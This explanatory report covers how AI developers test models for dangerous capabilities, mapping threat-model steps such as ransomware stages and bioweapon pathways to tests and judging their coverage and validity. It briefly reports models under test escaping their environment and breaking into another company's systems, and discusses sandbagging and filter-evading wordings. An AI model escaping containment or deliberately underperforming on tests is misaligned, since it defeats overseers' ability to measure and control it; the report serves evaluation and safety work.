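# Measuring and reporting the risk that dangerous-capability evaluations leave uncovered

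## What a dangerous-capability evaluation stands in for

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help a person do, something that a catastrophic harm would require, such as breaking into a well-defended computer network or planning the production of a biological weapon. AI developers run these tests before releasing a model and use the results to decide which safeguards it needs. The tests stand in for real attacks, because no developer can have a model help with a real attack to see whether it works. Testers instead give the model safer, cheaper tasks and infer from the results what it could do in a real attack.

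Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) gives three reasons why the company could not tell how much its best Claude models would help someone complete a complex project over several months, even though the models did well on the tests it could run. First, Anthropic does not know who the attackers would be or how skilled they would be. Second, experts disagree about how much tacit knowledge matters, meaning the ability to turn written theory into working practice. Third, Anthropic cannot run the dangerous tasks themselves, so it has to test on other tasks that draw on the relevant skills.

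One of its trials illustrates the difficulty. Participants had two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on the graders' rubric, and those with Claude Opus 4, with its safeguards removed, scored 63%. Every participant still made critical errors. These results leave unclear how much the model would help an attacker. Attackers more skilled than the participants might catch the errors, but a better plan would hardly matter if hands-on skill is the main obstacle.

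Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that safety assessments are falsely reassuring when they rely on tacit knowledge as a barrier. They cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses, which is limited evidence about biology, and past efforts to document how to produce viruses. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, also think skeptics somewhat overstate the importance of physical skill, but they expect that only trials in a real laboratory could answer those skeptics.

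### From a threat model to a release decision

Testing starts from a threat model, which describes who could cause a harm, with what resources, by which steps, and how bad the result would be. For a small criminal group extorting a company through its network, the threat model would describe the group (a handful of people, one decent programmer, some money for tools), the steps it would take, and the likely damage, perhaps weeks of halted business and a ransom in the millions. The sequence of steps is called the harm pathway, and every step must succeed for the harm to happen. Here the group has to get into the network, spread through it, copy and lock important files, and collect the payment.

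Many impressive skills make no difference on such a pathway. In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, Carter Musheno calls a capability dangerous when it "materially weakens a constraint in a credible pathway to harm". Musheno pictures a ladder and a gate. The gate is the point at which the harm becomes feasible for a particular actor. The ladder is what that actor already has, such as money, expertise, equipment or access, and AI adds rungs to it. A model that writes good intrusion code adds several rungs for the criminal group but few for a state hacking unit that already has such code.

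A proxy task is a safer or cheaper task that testers use in place of a real step. For the extortion group, it might be an exercise in which the model tries to take over a practice network instead of a real company's. A capability threshold is a level of capability at which a developer's policy requires stronger safeguards. Developers define these thresholds by what a model could do in the real world. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) covers systems that can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential. No test score translates directly into that threshold, so someone has to judge whether a model has reached it.

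In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) reduce the usual procedure to four steps. Evaluators list the ways a model could cause harm, design proxy tasks for them, try to get the model to do the tasks, and, if it can, trigger an action such as delaying release until someone has dealt with the risk. In practice, the process is more involved. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the document published with the model to report its tests, safeguards and release decision, describes tests on several snapshots from different points in training, including a "helpful-only" version without the usual refusals. Specialists write up the findings, colleagues comment, and a Responsible Scaling Officer makes the final determination.

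Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, shows each step from evaluation score to release. The model scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, where Anthropic treats anything above 0.80 as notable. Anthropic concluded only that the model may cross the threshold for known weapons, and applied the safeguards that crossing it would require. It released Fable 5.1 to the public with filters that block risky biology requests, and limited the more permissive Mythos 5.1 to vetted users.

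OpenAI's procedure is much the same. Under the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches a "High" threshold cannot be deployed until safeguards sufficiently minimize the risk, and a model that reaches "Critical" needs such safeguards even during development. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews one report on capabilities and another on safeguards. According to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the group then assesses the residual risk and advises company leaders on whether to deploy. The leaders can reject the advice, and a board committee oversees them.

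A developer can strengthen its safeguards before the evidence of a dangerous capability is conclusive. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, from August 2026, cites preliminary evidence that a coming model, Astra, might be Critical in cybersecurity as one reason for strengthening the company's monitoring and security. After more tests, OpenAI confirmed the designation, its first at that level, in *Path to Astra* on September 1. OpenAI is also revising the framework itself, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, a month after the company disclosed that models under test had escaped their test environment and broken into another AI company's systems.

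### Four gaps

People often speak of a single gap between evaluations and reality. There are four, and each needs a different repair.

A step on the pathway may have no test at all. Ho and Berg reviewed the biological evaluations of eight AI companies and found that the tests barely covered physical laboratory skill or access to a well-equipped laboratory, two things that skeptics care about most. Such a laboratory is expensive and hard to acquire without anyone noticing.

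A step may also have a test that resembles it poorly. In one common biology benchmark, the model looks for errors planted in published laboratory protocols, but Ho and Berg point out that an attacker could read the correct version. Scoring can also go wrong. Anthropic plans to retire a test of whether a model can design DNA fragments that evade screening at gene-synthesis companies, partly because the automatic grader may pass designs that would not work and reject some approaches that might. Poor realism can make the estimate of danger too high or too low.

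Elicitation, the effort testers make to get a model's best performance, can fall short even when the task is realistic. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives an example from a benchmark of buffer overflows, a common kind of software flaw. GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of the flaws. When other researchers gave the same model better scaffolding, the software that supplies it with tools and a way of working, it exploited 71% on a single attempt and all of them with several. More recently, Anthropic's helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 still refused or underperformed on a small fraction of biology tasks, though Anthropic does not think this changed its conclusions much.

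Finally, safeguards can fail no matter how well the developer understands the model. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the filters meant to stop Claude from helping with biological weapons did not run on contractors' traffic between May 2025 and April 2026. Better capability tests would not have prevented this failure.

| Gap | In the extortion case | Part of uncovered risk? |
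|---|---|---|
| Untested step | Nobody tests whether the model helps the group collect and hide the ransom | Yes |
| Unrealistic test | The practice network has no security staff watching it | Yes |
| Weak elicitation | Testers allow one attempt with basic tools; the group would make hundreds with better ones | Yes, where attackers would get more out of the model than testers did |
| Imperfect safeguards | The group finds a wording that gets past the filter | No, but it adds to residual risk |

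Uncovered risk is the part of the risk about which the tests give little or no information, because a step is untested or the test doesn't resemble it closely enough. Weak elicitation is an example of poor resemblance when the testers use worse tools and less effort than real attackers would. Residual risk is all the risk that remains once safeguards are in place, including uncovered risk. If tests have measured a danger well and filters stop nine in ten attempts, the remaining attempts are residual risk, but none of that risk is uncovered. Filters may well also reduce a danger that nobody tested for, but the developer can't calculate how much of it remains without knowing how large it was before filtering.

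### What a low score rules out

A low score is stronger evidence about risk than a high one, because most proxies are easier than the step they replace. A model that cannot take over an undefended practice network is unlikely to take over a company's network with a security team on watch, but one that succeeds on the practice network may or may not manage the real one. Ho and Berg take poor performance on the biology benchmarks as a good sign that a model adds little risk, and call good performance "highly ambiguous".

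Failing an easy proxy task is stronger evidence than passing it, as some invented figures show. Suppose testers put the chance that a model could help with some step at 20%. Because the proxy is easy, a model with the real ability would pass 95% of the time, and a model without it would still pass 70% of the time. By Bayes' rule, a pass raises the 20% only to about 25% (0.19 divided by 0.75), while a failure cuts it to 4% (0.01 divided by 0.25).

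Success on a harder proxy is stronger evidence that a model has the dangerous capability. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of laboratory troubleshooting questions, expert virologists with internet access average 22.1% on questions in their own specialties, and Mythos 5.1 scored 58%. Ho and Berg, writing about earlier models, thought that beating experts on this test lent some credibility to the idea that AI could help amateurs, but they remained wary of inferring real help from any question-and-answer format.

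A low score is reassuring only under certain conditions, and *Declare and Justify* sets out the main ones. Success at the proxy has to be necessary for success at the real task. If the extortion group can buy a stolen password, it doesn't need the skill at finding software flaws that the test measured. The evaluators also have to have thought of every threat that the attackers would think of, and to have elicited the model's capabilities properly. If, in the figures above, poor elicitation meant that a capable model passed only 50% of the time and an incapable one 40%, a failure would lower the probability that the model is capable only to 17%, slightly below where it started.

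A model might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Or the result might go out of date, because further training, new scaffolding or material supplied in the prompt gives the model a skill it lacked when tested. Barnett and Thiergart allow that evaluators could in principle stay ahead of human attackers, since they need only get more out of the model than the attackers can. Evaluators have versions without refusals and can retrain the model for the dangerous task. That advantage mostly disappears if the developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, or someone steals them.

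Barnett and Thiergart also argue that no evaluation can set an upper bound on what a model can do, because nobody has a principled way to tell when elicitation is complete. This seems right as a point about proof, but it does not make low scores worthless. Apollo Research, which tests AI models, shares the worry about elicitation in *The Evals Gap* (2024) but still grants that failing to find a capability is some evidence that the model lacks it. A failure after weeks of serious attempts with good tools should count for more than a failure on the first try, though nobody can yet say how much more.

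### From precursor tests to overall assessments

The ambiguity of high scores mattered less while models were failing the tests. Anthropic's first policy, in September 2023, consisted of if-then commitments, which required stricter safeguards if a model passed a threshold. To avoid discovering a dangerous capability too late, evaluators tested for precursor capabilities, which are lesser skills they expected to appear first. They counted on a buffer between the precursor and the dangerous capability. Barnett and Thiergart objected that this buffer might be shorter than the interval between tests, or that the two capabilities might appear together.

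Coverage was also thin. In November 2024 Apollo Research reported that the developers, government agencies and other evaluators it had spoken to shared a belief that existing tests could only "spot-check" their risk domains. As Apollo acknowledged, this was an impression from conversations, not a finding from a systematic survey.

Scores then rose, but in the planning trial Opus 4 still fell short of the 2.8-fold improvement that Anthropic had set as its threshold for stronger safeguards. Anthropic applied the safeguards anyway, in May 2025, because it was no longer comfortable ruling out the need for them. When it announced the third version of its policy in February 2026, the company described a "zone of ambiguity" in biology (Anthropic, 2026). Its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could not argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results were not strong evidence that the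 risk was high either. Slower studies were also inconclusive, partly because more powerful models were out by the time they finished.

The 2026 policy therefore puts more weight on risk reports, periodic documents that assess the overall risk from all of a developer's models. The system card for Mythos Preview, the first under the new policy, puts less emphasis on whether a given test rules a threshold in or out. Thresholds remain, but Anthropic now recommends that developers who reach them make a strong argument for safety, since it cannot specify in advance which evaluations would decide the question. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, takes a similar approach. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. OpenAI treats safety cases as an aspiration for now.

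These assessments rely more on judgment. Mythos Preview reached the ceiling of many of Anthropic's most objective tests, so the company relied on trends it called highly noisy and staff impressions it called inherently subjective. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that by August, Anthropic was less confident in its assessment of one unreleased model than in its earlier assessments, because its most concrete tests no longer registered gains in capability. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the outside research organization GovAI welcomes the risk reports as a gain in transparency, notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting, and worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

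## Breaking a threat model into steps and matching tests to them

A developer that judges risk from many tests together needs to know which part of the threat each test addresses. One way to find out is to write the threat model as a sequence of steps and list each test beside the step it informs, which shows the steps that have no test. An earlier stage is to list the ways people could misuse the system. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) reports that most organisations do not do this systematically.

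### From scenario to steps

The first step is to specify the actor, the actor's resources, the target and the harm. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) built nine cyberattack scenarios by combining types of attacker, target and route. In one, which is close to the extortion case, a gang of about ten people rents ransomware, software that locks a victim's files, from a criminal supplier. The gang uses it against companies with 75 to 250 employees, hoping for an average ransom of about $100,000. The companies handle the basics of security well but have few staff to respond to alarms. These details change what a test result means, because a model that can break into such a company may be no use against a bank with a round-the-clock security team.

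There are far more combinations than anyone can model. Murray and colleagues favoured scenarios that had been common in the past, that were realistic for the attacker, and in which they expected AI to help. These filters are sensible, but past frequency is a poor guide to attacks that only became practical with AI, and the third filter relies on a judgement about how much AI helps, which the tests are supposed to measure. A developer should record the rejected scenarios, with reasons, and reconsider them when a new model arrives.

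Next comes the list of steps. For the extortion group, the four stages sketched earlier become six, because choosing a victim and staying clear of its security staff are jobs in their own right:

1. Reconnaissance: the group looks for companies with exposed systems and enough money to pay.
2. First access: it gets into one machine.
3. Movement through the network: it spreads to the machines that matter.
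4. Avoiding active defenders: it keeps the security staff from noticing or stopping it.
5. Theft or encryption of data: it copies important files, locks them, or both.
6. Extortion and payment: it persuades the company to pay and collects the money.

A useful rule from Murray and colleagues is to list a step only if failing at it would ruin the whole attack. They left out "persistence" (keeping access after a machine restarts or a password changes) because a gang that works fast may not need it.

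The developer then marks the bottlenecks, the steps at which this actor would probably fail without help. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), an account of practice among large AI developers, describes tests built around them. Domain experts name the skills or knowledge that hold attackers back, and testers check whether the model supplies them. If it doesn't, the developer can argue that the obstacle is still there. This saves a great deal of testing, but it works only if the experts have named the right obstacle. The Forum's example is coming up with ideas for new biological threats. Experts may agree that this is a bottleneck, and the model may be bad at it, yet the model could still help with something nobody tested. Anthropic cites weak ideation, along with poor strategic judgment and mistakes that only an expert would catch, as reasons for holding that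 Mythos 5.1 falls short of its threshold for novel weapons.

AI help matters less on steps that the actor can already manage. To save effort, Murray and colleagues did not ask experts how AI would change any step that the gang had at least an 85% chance of completing without it. This loses little for a single step, since even perfect help raises an 85% chance by a factor of only 1.18. But four steps of the ransomware attack met the cut-off, not counting the preparations, which they assumed always succeed. By their estimates, the gang completes all four about 59% of the time, so perfect help with all of them would raise its chance of success 1.7-fold. Which steps can be skipped also depends on the actor, because an amateur might fail at steps that this gang usually completes.

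For each step, the developer should then ask how else the group could get past it. It might buy a stolen password instead of exploiting a software flaw, or trick an employee into letting it in. Murray and colleagues label such options in three ways. AND means the attacker needs every technique. OR means any one will do and the attacker can try them all, so each extra technique raises the chance of success. CHOICE means any one will do but the attacker can try only one, so its chance of success is that of the technique it picks.

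Evaluators add tests to the table only after listing the steps, and a test rarely matches exactly one step. The Frontier Model Forum describes threat simulations, in which people carry out a long stretch of a pathway with and without the model. Such a test provides evidence about several steps and the transitions between them, and it doesn't require anyone to guess the bottleneck in advance. Developers also compare a new model's general benchmark scores with those of an older model that they judged safe. This helps rule out weak models, but it doesn't provide evidence about any particular step, so it should stay outside the table.

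### Every step, but any pathway

An attacker must complete every step in a pathway, so the steps are in series. If p₁, p₂, …, pₙ are the chances of success at each step, given success at the earlier ones, the chance of completing the pathway is p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ. A pathway is therefore never more likely to succeed than its hardest step. Separate pathways are in parallel, because the attacker needs only one. If the attacker can try two independent pathways, A and B, the chance that at least one works is P(A) + P(B) − P(A)P(B), which is never lower than the chance that the easier one works.

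Omitting a step therefore makes an attack look easier than it is, because it amounts to assuming that the step always succeeds. With three steps at 50% each, the attack succeeds 12.5% of the time, and dropping one step doubles the estimate to 25%. Omitting a pathway makes the risk look smaller. Suppose a developer tests one pathway thoroughly and puts its chance of success at 2%, but nobody has listed another that works 20% of the time. The real chance that an attack succeeds is 21.6%, and more testing of the first pathway would not reveal this. When time is short, it is usually better spent looking for missing pathways.

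An important exception concerns how much the model adds. Suppose attackers complete the omitted step 10% of the time without the model and 50% with it, and get through all the other steps 20% of the time either way. The model raises their overall chance of success from 2% to 10%. An analyst who left the step out would get 20% in both cases and conclude that the attack is easy and that the model makes no difference. The second conclusion could be the more serious mistake for a developer deciding whether to release the model.

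The ransomware scenario models a deliberately narrow pathway, covering only break-ins through software flaws. In the industry survey that Murray and colleagues cite, flaws were the root cause of 29% of ransomware incidents at companies with 100 to 250 employees, and compromised passwords and other credentials were the cause of 30%. They therefore multiplied their count of gangs by 0.29 and modelled the purchase of credentials in a separate scenario. Treating the first scenario's result as the whole risk of ransomware would leave out about seven in ten incidents.

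They acknowledge that requiring every step to succeed is also a simplification. The gang in their example has to both steal the data and encrypt it, but they note that one well-known group now mostly just steals. Step 5 of the extortion case allows for this by joining theft and encryption with "or", so a test of encryption alone would cover only one way to complete the step.

A model's failure at one step does not always block the pathway, because an attacker may be able to use another model for that step. The Forum points out that testers usually examine one model at a time, while an attacker could use one model for ideas and another for the details.

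### Two published mappings

Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 has a table that ties its chemical and biological tests to the weapons they bear on. In outline:

| Weapons | Tests |
|---|---|
| Known and novel, chemical and biological | Experts and non-experts try to draw dangerous help out of the model ("red teaming"); biologists paired with AI specialists try to match world-leading specialists |
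| Known, biological only | Two long virology tasks; virology questions with images; designing DNA fragments that evade screening |
| Novel, biological only | Modelling and designing RNA sequences; predicting the properties of virus shells |

The table shows which of Anthropic's two weapons thresholds each result bears on. Its row labels also show that every automated test concerns biology. The evidence specific to chemistry comes from red teaming, in which two chemists rated the model's help as comparable to a knowledgeable expert's and a third gave it 0 out of 4. Readers have to find this disagreement in the text, because the table groups chemistry with biology.

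A larger omission is the steps towards making a weapon, since each row of the table is a kind of weapon. Anthropic writes that the processes it evaluates are prone to failure and "frequently have many bottlenecks", but the table names none of these bottlenecks. Every row has at least one test, so no empty cell marks an untested step. Hands-on laboratory work, which Ho and Berg found companies' tests barely covered, has no row of its own. Anthropic also intends to retire the DNA screening test. A table organised by steps might then show a new gap, but this one will only list one test fewer.

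Anthropic has some of the material for a finer table. Its red teamers rated the feasibility of whole plans from 0 (critical gaps or fundamental errors across several steps) to 3 (a credible pathway from end to end). An expert almost has to consider the individual steps to give such a rating, but the card includes only the overall score. The written comments are more specific. Reviewers found the model very strong at choosing scenarios and at logistics, while the plans that Anthropic's own science fellows made with it had significant gaps in protocols and operations. Sorting these comments by step, at the same level of generality, would show readers where the model helps and where it doesn't.

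Cybersecurity already has a list of steps in ATT&CK, a catalogue of methods that real attackers use, maintained by the American research non-profit MITRE. ATT&CK groups these methods into tactics, which are aims such as getting into a network or spreading through it, and techniques, which are ways of achieving those aims. Murray and colleagues preferred it to an attack tree, a diagram that branches wherever the attacker has a choice. A tree has to describe one particular network, which may not resemble others, and filling it in would take more expert estimates than anyone could collect. However, a list of tactics shows alternative pathways less clearly than a tree would.

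They decided which of the fourteen tactics in the version they used were needed for the ransomware attack, then matched two benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench, to those tactics. Cybench consists of 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench consists of 40 real software flaws from programmes that pay people to report them.

| ATT&CK tactic | Treatment in the ransomware model | Benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance; resource development | Included, assumed to succeed every time | None |
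| Initial access; execution; privilege escalation | Included | BountyBench |
| Lateral movement | Included | Cybench, without a good fit |
| Discovery; collection; command and control; exfiltration | Included, at least 85% likely to succeed without AI | None |
| Impact: encryption | Included | Cybench |
| Impact: extortion | Included | Cybench, without a good fit |
| Persistence | Left out as optional | None |
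| Defense evasion; credential access | Left out to avoid counting them twice | None |

This table is much more open than Anthropic's. It has empty cells, and Murray and colleagues give a reason for every inclusion and exclusion. They admit that neither benchmark is ideal for lateral movement or extortion. They chose Cybench for extortion because its cryptography puzzles might indicate how well a gang could lock files, which might in turn affect the negotiation, but solving these puzzles is very different from persuading a victim to pay. They rejected most of the two dozen benchmarks they looked at, often because the questions were multiple choice or a language model did the grading. They list the lack of any benchmark for social engineering, the manipulation of people, as a limitation.

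Murray and colleagues fold defense evasion into the other steps, reasoning that an expert who estimates the chance of spreading through a network will already allow for the defenders. This is sensible for estimating risk, but it leaves defense evasion without its own row when reporting coverage, so readers cannot see that no benchmark tests the model against defenders. The extortion case therefore keeps defense evasion as a separate step.

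A mapping like this also goes out of date as the catalogue changes. In April 2026, version 19 split defense evasion into two tactics, Stealth and Defense Impairment (MITRE, *Updates*, 2026). A developer that used the older list now has one row where there should be two, and a test of whether a model can hide from defenders may reveal little about whether it can disable their tools. Version 20 added an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure and techniques that involve AI (MITRE, *Updates*, October 2026). A published mapping should therefore state which version it uses. The catalogue also draws on what attackers have already done, so it may not list a pathway that AI newly makes practical until someone has used it.

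### Counting what public benchmarks cover

Both of these mappings start with a threat and look for tests, whereas *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) starts with tests and identifies the risks they cover. It matches 194,955 questions from public benchmarks to risks listed in the Code of Practice that accompanies the European Union's AI Act. The list includes thirteen capabilities, which are things a model can do, such as attacking computer systems or evading human oversight. It also includes nine propensities, which are things a model tends to do, such as hallucinating (presenting false information as fact).

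They chose the benchmarks by reviewing the public documents of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google, and excluded tests of pure coding or mathematics. They kept five well-known benchmarks and added a sixth, Humanity's Last Exam, to see whether newer questions written by experts did any better. MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, is by far the largest and supplied 115,700 of the total.

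There were too many questions to label by hand, so a language model labelled them. Experts first labelled a sample of 597 questions, with at least 30 from each benchmark, and settled their disagreements by discussion. Prandi and colleagues then compared three models' labels with the experts' and picked the best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. Its agreement with the experts, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement), was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities.

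| Category | Questions | Average share of a benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 104,640 | 61.6% |
| Unreliable performance | 36,258 | 31.2% |
| Discriminatory bias | 56,249 | 17.2% |
| Offensive cyber capabilities | 31 | 0.02% |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities | 17 | 0.004% |
| Autonomy | 5 | 0.002% |
| Evading human oversight | 0 | 0% |
| Self-replication or self-improvement | 0 | 0% |
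| Automated AI research and development | 0 | 0% |

The shares are averages across the six benchmarks, so that MMLU does not dominate the results. They add up to more than 100% because one question can fall into several categories. The benchmarks also had no questions about two propensities, colluding with other AI systems and coming into conflict with them.

The large numbers overstate what the benchmarks test. Most of the hallucination questions come from MMLU, where the judge treated a wrong answer to a factual question as a hallucination. Prandi and colleagues concede that this confuses making things up with not knowing the answer. They also found 9,502 questions on handling images and other media, but most of these only describe a picture in words.

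The small counts have a different weakness, because the validation hardly tests them. If only 31 questions in the whole collection concern cyberattacks and 17 concern weapons, a sample of 597 would probably contain none of either. The kappa scores therefore show that the judge labels common categories well, but they show almost nothing about rare ones. Prandi and colleagues argue that the zeros would hold even with a good deal of labelling error. They are probably right, since people who write general exams have little reason to ask about escaping human oversight, but the exact counts of 31 and 17 are less reliable.

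The study's most important limit is its choice of benchmarks. Prandi and colleagues counted only public ones, though they acknowledge that companies run more specialised tests, often in private and with outside evaluators. They reply, fairly, that confidential tests cannot serve public accountability. But their own survey lists tests by SecureBio, the group behind some of the virology tests in Anthropic's system card, as in use at OpenAI and Anthropic, and those tests are not among the six benchmarks in the study. The study is therefore good evidence that a company cannot show it has examined catastrophic risks by pointing to general benchmarks, but poor evidence for the broader suggestion that developers are "flying blind". By September 2026, at least, Anthropic was reporting tests of whether a model can complete covert side tasks without detection and of how much it speeds up AI research,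 two areas close to those where Prandi and colleagues found nothing.

### Four steps out of six

Suppose the developer in the extortion case has four tests. The model must research potential victims in the first, break into deliberately flawed servers in the second, take over a practice network with no security staff in the third, and find and encrypt marked files in the fourth. These tests provide evidence about steps 1, 2, 3 and 5, respectively. None of them measures whether the model can avoid active defenders (step 4) or help with extortion and payment (step 6). The developer could truthfully report that its tests cover four of the six steps.

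Readers can learn little about the risk from the count of four tested steps out of six, partly because the count is the same whatever the results. If the model fails badly at the break-in exercise and the group has no other way in, the two untested steps hardly matter, because the group never reaches them. If the model passes all four tests, the outcome depends on the two untested steps.

The untested steps may also be the ones that matter most. Testers can cheaply build a flawed server and easily tell whether the model got in, but a live security team is expensive and they can't conduct a real ransom negotiation. Tests therefore tend to cover the steps that are easy to imitate, and there is no reason to expect those to be the bottlenecks. In Murray and colleagues' ransomware scenario, getting the victim to pay is the step least likely to succeed, at about 30% without AI.

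The share of steps covered also depends on how the developer divides the pathway. If it splits first access into three techniques and already has an exercise for each, it can report covering six of eight steps instead of four of six, which raises coverage from 67% to 75% without any new tests.

A weighted share is meant to account for some steps mattering more than others. Suppose an expert gives the six steps weights of 5, 20, 15, 25, 5 and 30, so that the tested steps add up to 45%. Another expert thinks criminals already know how to collect a ransom and moves 25 of the 30 points for extortion to first access, which raises the total for the same tests to 70%. Nobody has measured these weights, so the percentage mostly reflects who chose them. Adding is also the wrong operation for steps in series. A share of 70% suggests that most of the risk is understood, but if an untested step decides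 whether the attack works, the attack's chance of success could still be almost anywhere between zero and that of the hardest tested step.

Prandi and colleagues ran into a version of this problem when they grouped their categories into four broad risks. Harmful manipulation had 88.2% coverage, far more than the other three. They got that figure by adding up five categories, mainly hallucination and bias, and only 642 of the 171,846 entries concern manipulation, persuasion or deception. Cyber offence had 0.8% coverage, mostly from questions about lawlessness in general.

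A full table avoids both problems because it does not combine anything. For the extortion case, with three ways of getting in, it would look like this:

| Step | Through a software flaw | With a bought password | By tricking an employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Reconnaissance | Victim research | Victim research | Victim research |
| 2. First access | Flawed servers | **No test** (the group can pay for this) | **No test** |
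| 3. Movement through the network | Practice network | Practice network | Practice network |
| 4. Avoiding active defenders | **No test** | **No test** | **No test** |
| 5. Theft or encryption of data | Marked files | Marked files | Marked files |
| 6. Extortion and payment | **No test** | **No test** | **No test** |

The tests fill ten of the table's eighteen cells, and "four out of six" describes only the first column. The break-in exercise is also less decisive than it looked, because if a model fails it, the group still has two other ways in. Some empty cells matter more than others. The group doesn't need a model to buy a password, so a test there would add little, but nobody knows how much a model could help it trick an employee. A complete table would also include each test's result and a grade for how closely the test resembles the real step.

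Such a table takes more space than a percentage, and for weapons, a detailed list of steps could help an attacker. A developer can describe those steps in general terms in public and show the details to outside reviewers. The table will also omit any pathway that nobody thought of. A short list below it of the pathways the developer considered and dropped, with reasons, would at least let an outside expert notice one that is missing.

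## Judging how closely a test resembles the real step

A filled cell in the coverage table shows only that a test exists. How much a developer can learn from the result depends on the test's fidelity, meaning how closely its task, conditions and scoring resemble the real step. Psychologists have a similar problem, because they can't observe a personality trait directly and have to infer it from a questionnaire. They use the term construct validity for whether a test measures what it is meant to measure. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) applies the idea to AI. For example, people mostly care whether a model can do mathematics, not whether it does well on a particular mathematics benchmark.

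### Questions to ask of a test

A test can be valid in one way and not in another, so it helps to ask about each kind separately. The last column of this table applies the questions to the practice network in the extortion case.

| Kind of validity | Question for the evaluator | For the practice network |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Does the task include what makes the real step hard? | Does the network have the access controls that usually stop intruders from spreading? |
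| Convergent | Do other tests of the same ability agree? | Do the models that do best here also do best on a different practice network? |
| Discriminant | Does the score reflect this ability, and not something else? | Does the ranking just follow the models' general knowledge? |
| Predictive | Does the score forecast success at the real step, or at something much closer to it? | Do models that succeed here also succeed when a company hires testers to attack its real network? |
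| Ecological | Are the conditions the ones an attacker would face? | Is anyone watching the network? |

For catastrophic harms, predictive validity is the hardest kind to establish, because nobody can run the real step and compare it with the test. Trials with people can partly fill this gap. Ordinary work is easier to observe, and benchmarks seem to predict it poorly. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that the model completes at a given success rate. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the horizons implied by benchmark scores with those OpenAI and Google report for work inside their own companies. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark-based horizons were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. These ratios are rough, because Naam extrapolated the benchmark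 horizons from an index of many scores. But even a gap a tenth as large would mean that success on tidy tasks greatly overstates success on messy ones.

### Biology questions and laboratory work

Anthropic's DNA-screening test, which the company plans to drop, fails mainly because of its scoring. A design helps an attacker only if it gets past the screening and also works biologically, but the automatic grader can accept designs that wouldn't work and reject ones that would. If it made only the first kind of error, a low score would still be reassuring. Because it can make both, neither a high score nor a low one sets a limit on what the model can do.

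The Virology Capabilities Test has a different problem, because models have passed the human score that made it easy to interpret. While models scored below the expert average of 22.1%, a developer could say that they knew less about laboratory troubleshooting than a specialist. Mythos 5.1's 58% rules out that argument, but it's hard to say what should replace it. The experts presumably do competent laboratory work, so competence can't depend on a high score on these questions. A model that scores 58% may have much broader troubleshooting knowledge than any one virologist and still be of limited use to a novice who can't describe what went wrong. Models can still score much higher on the test, but there is no human score above 22.1% to compare their results with.

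Making questions more realistic can change scores a great deal. LAB-Bench, released in 2024, tested practical biology research skills with multiple-choice questions, and often included the exact figure or DNA sequence the model needed. *LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026) replaced it with more than 1,900 tasks in which the model usually has to write its own answer, and often has to find the right paper, file or database entry first. Accuracy fell by 26 to 46 percentage points, depending on the model and the type of task.

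Laurent and colleagues attribute the fall to the more realistic framing. Realism probably explains a large part of it, but they also wrote mostly new questions, aimed at longer protocols and more obscure data, so the fall also reflects harder questions. Their questions about figures and tables allow a cleaner comparison. Each comes in three versions, in which the model gets the image alone, gets the whole paper, or has to find the paper itself. The question stays the same, so any difference in scores comes from the conditions. A developer could run a dangerous-capability task at two or three levels of realism in the same way and report how much the score drops from one level to the next.

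Evaluators can also improve content validity by taking tasks from real work instead of asking experts to invent them. *BenchBench-Protocol* (Sivakumar, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) contains 149 tasks built from changes that scientists made to published laboratory protocols during their own experiments. Claude Opus 5 earned 59.2% of the available credit, and eight other models earned between 34.1% and 47.1%. The models did worse where a task called for tacit knowledge, such as a feel for which of several workable approaches an expert would choose. However, the model gets only one chance to answer and can't ask about the scientist's equipment. Sivakumar and colleagues also note that the benchmark doesn't measure whether the model's advice improves laboratory results.

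### Cyber ranges and simulated people

A cyber range is a simulated computer network that testers build for practice attacks. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, built a range called Zero Energy to be harder than its earlier ones, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 1, 2026) reports that both OpenAI models took over the network in every completed run, without human help. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never did. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the result does not show what the public can get them to do.

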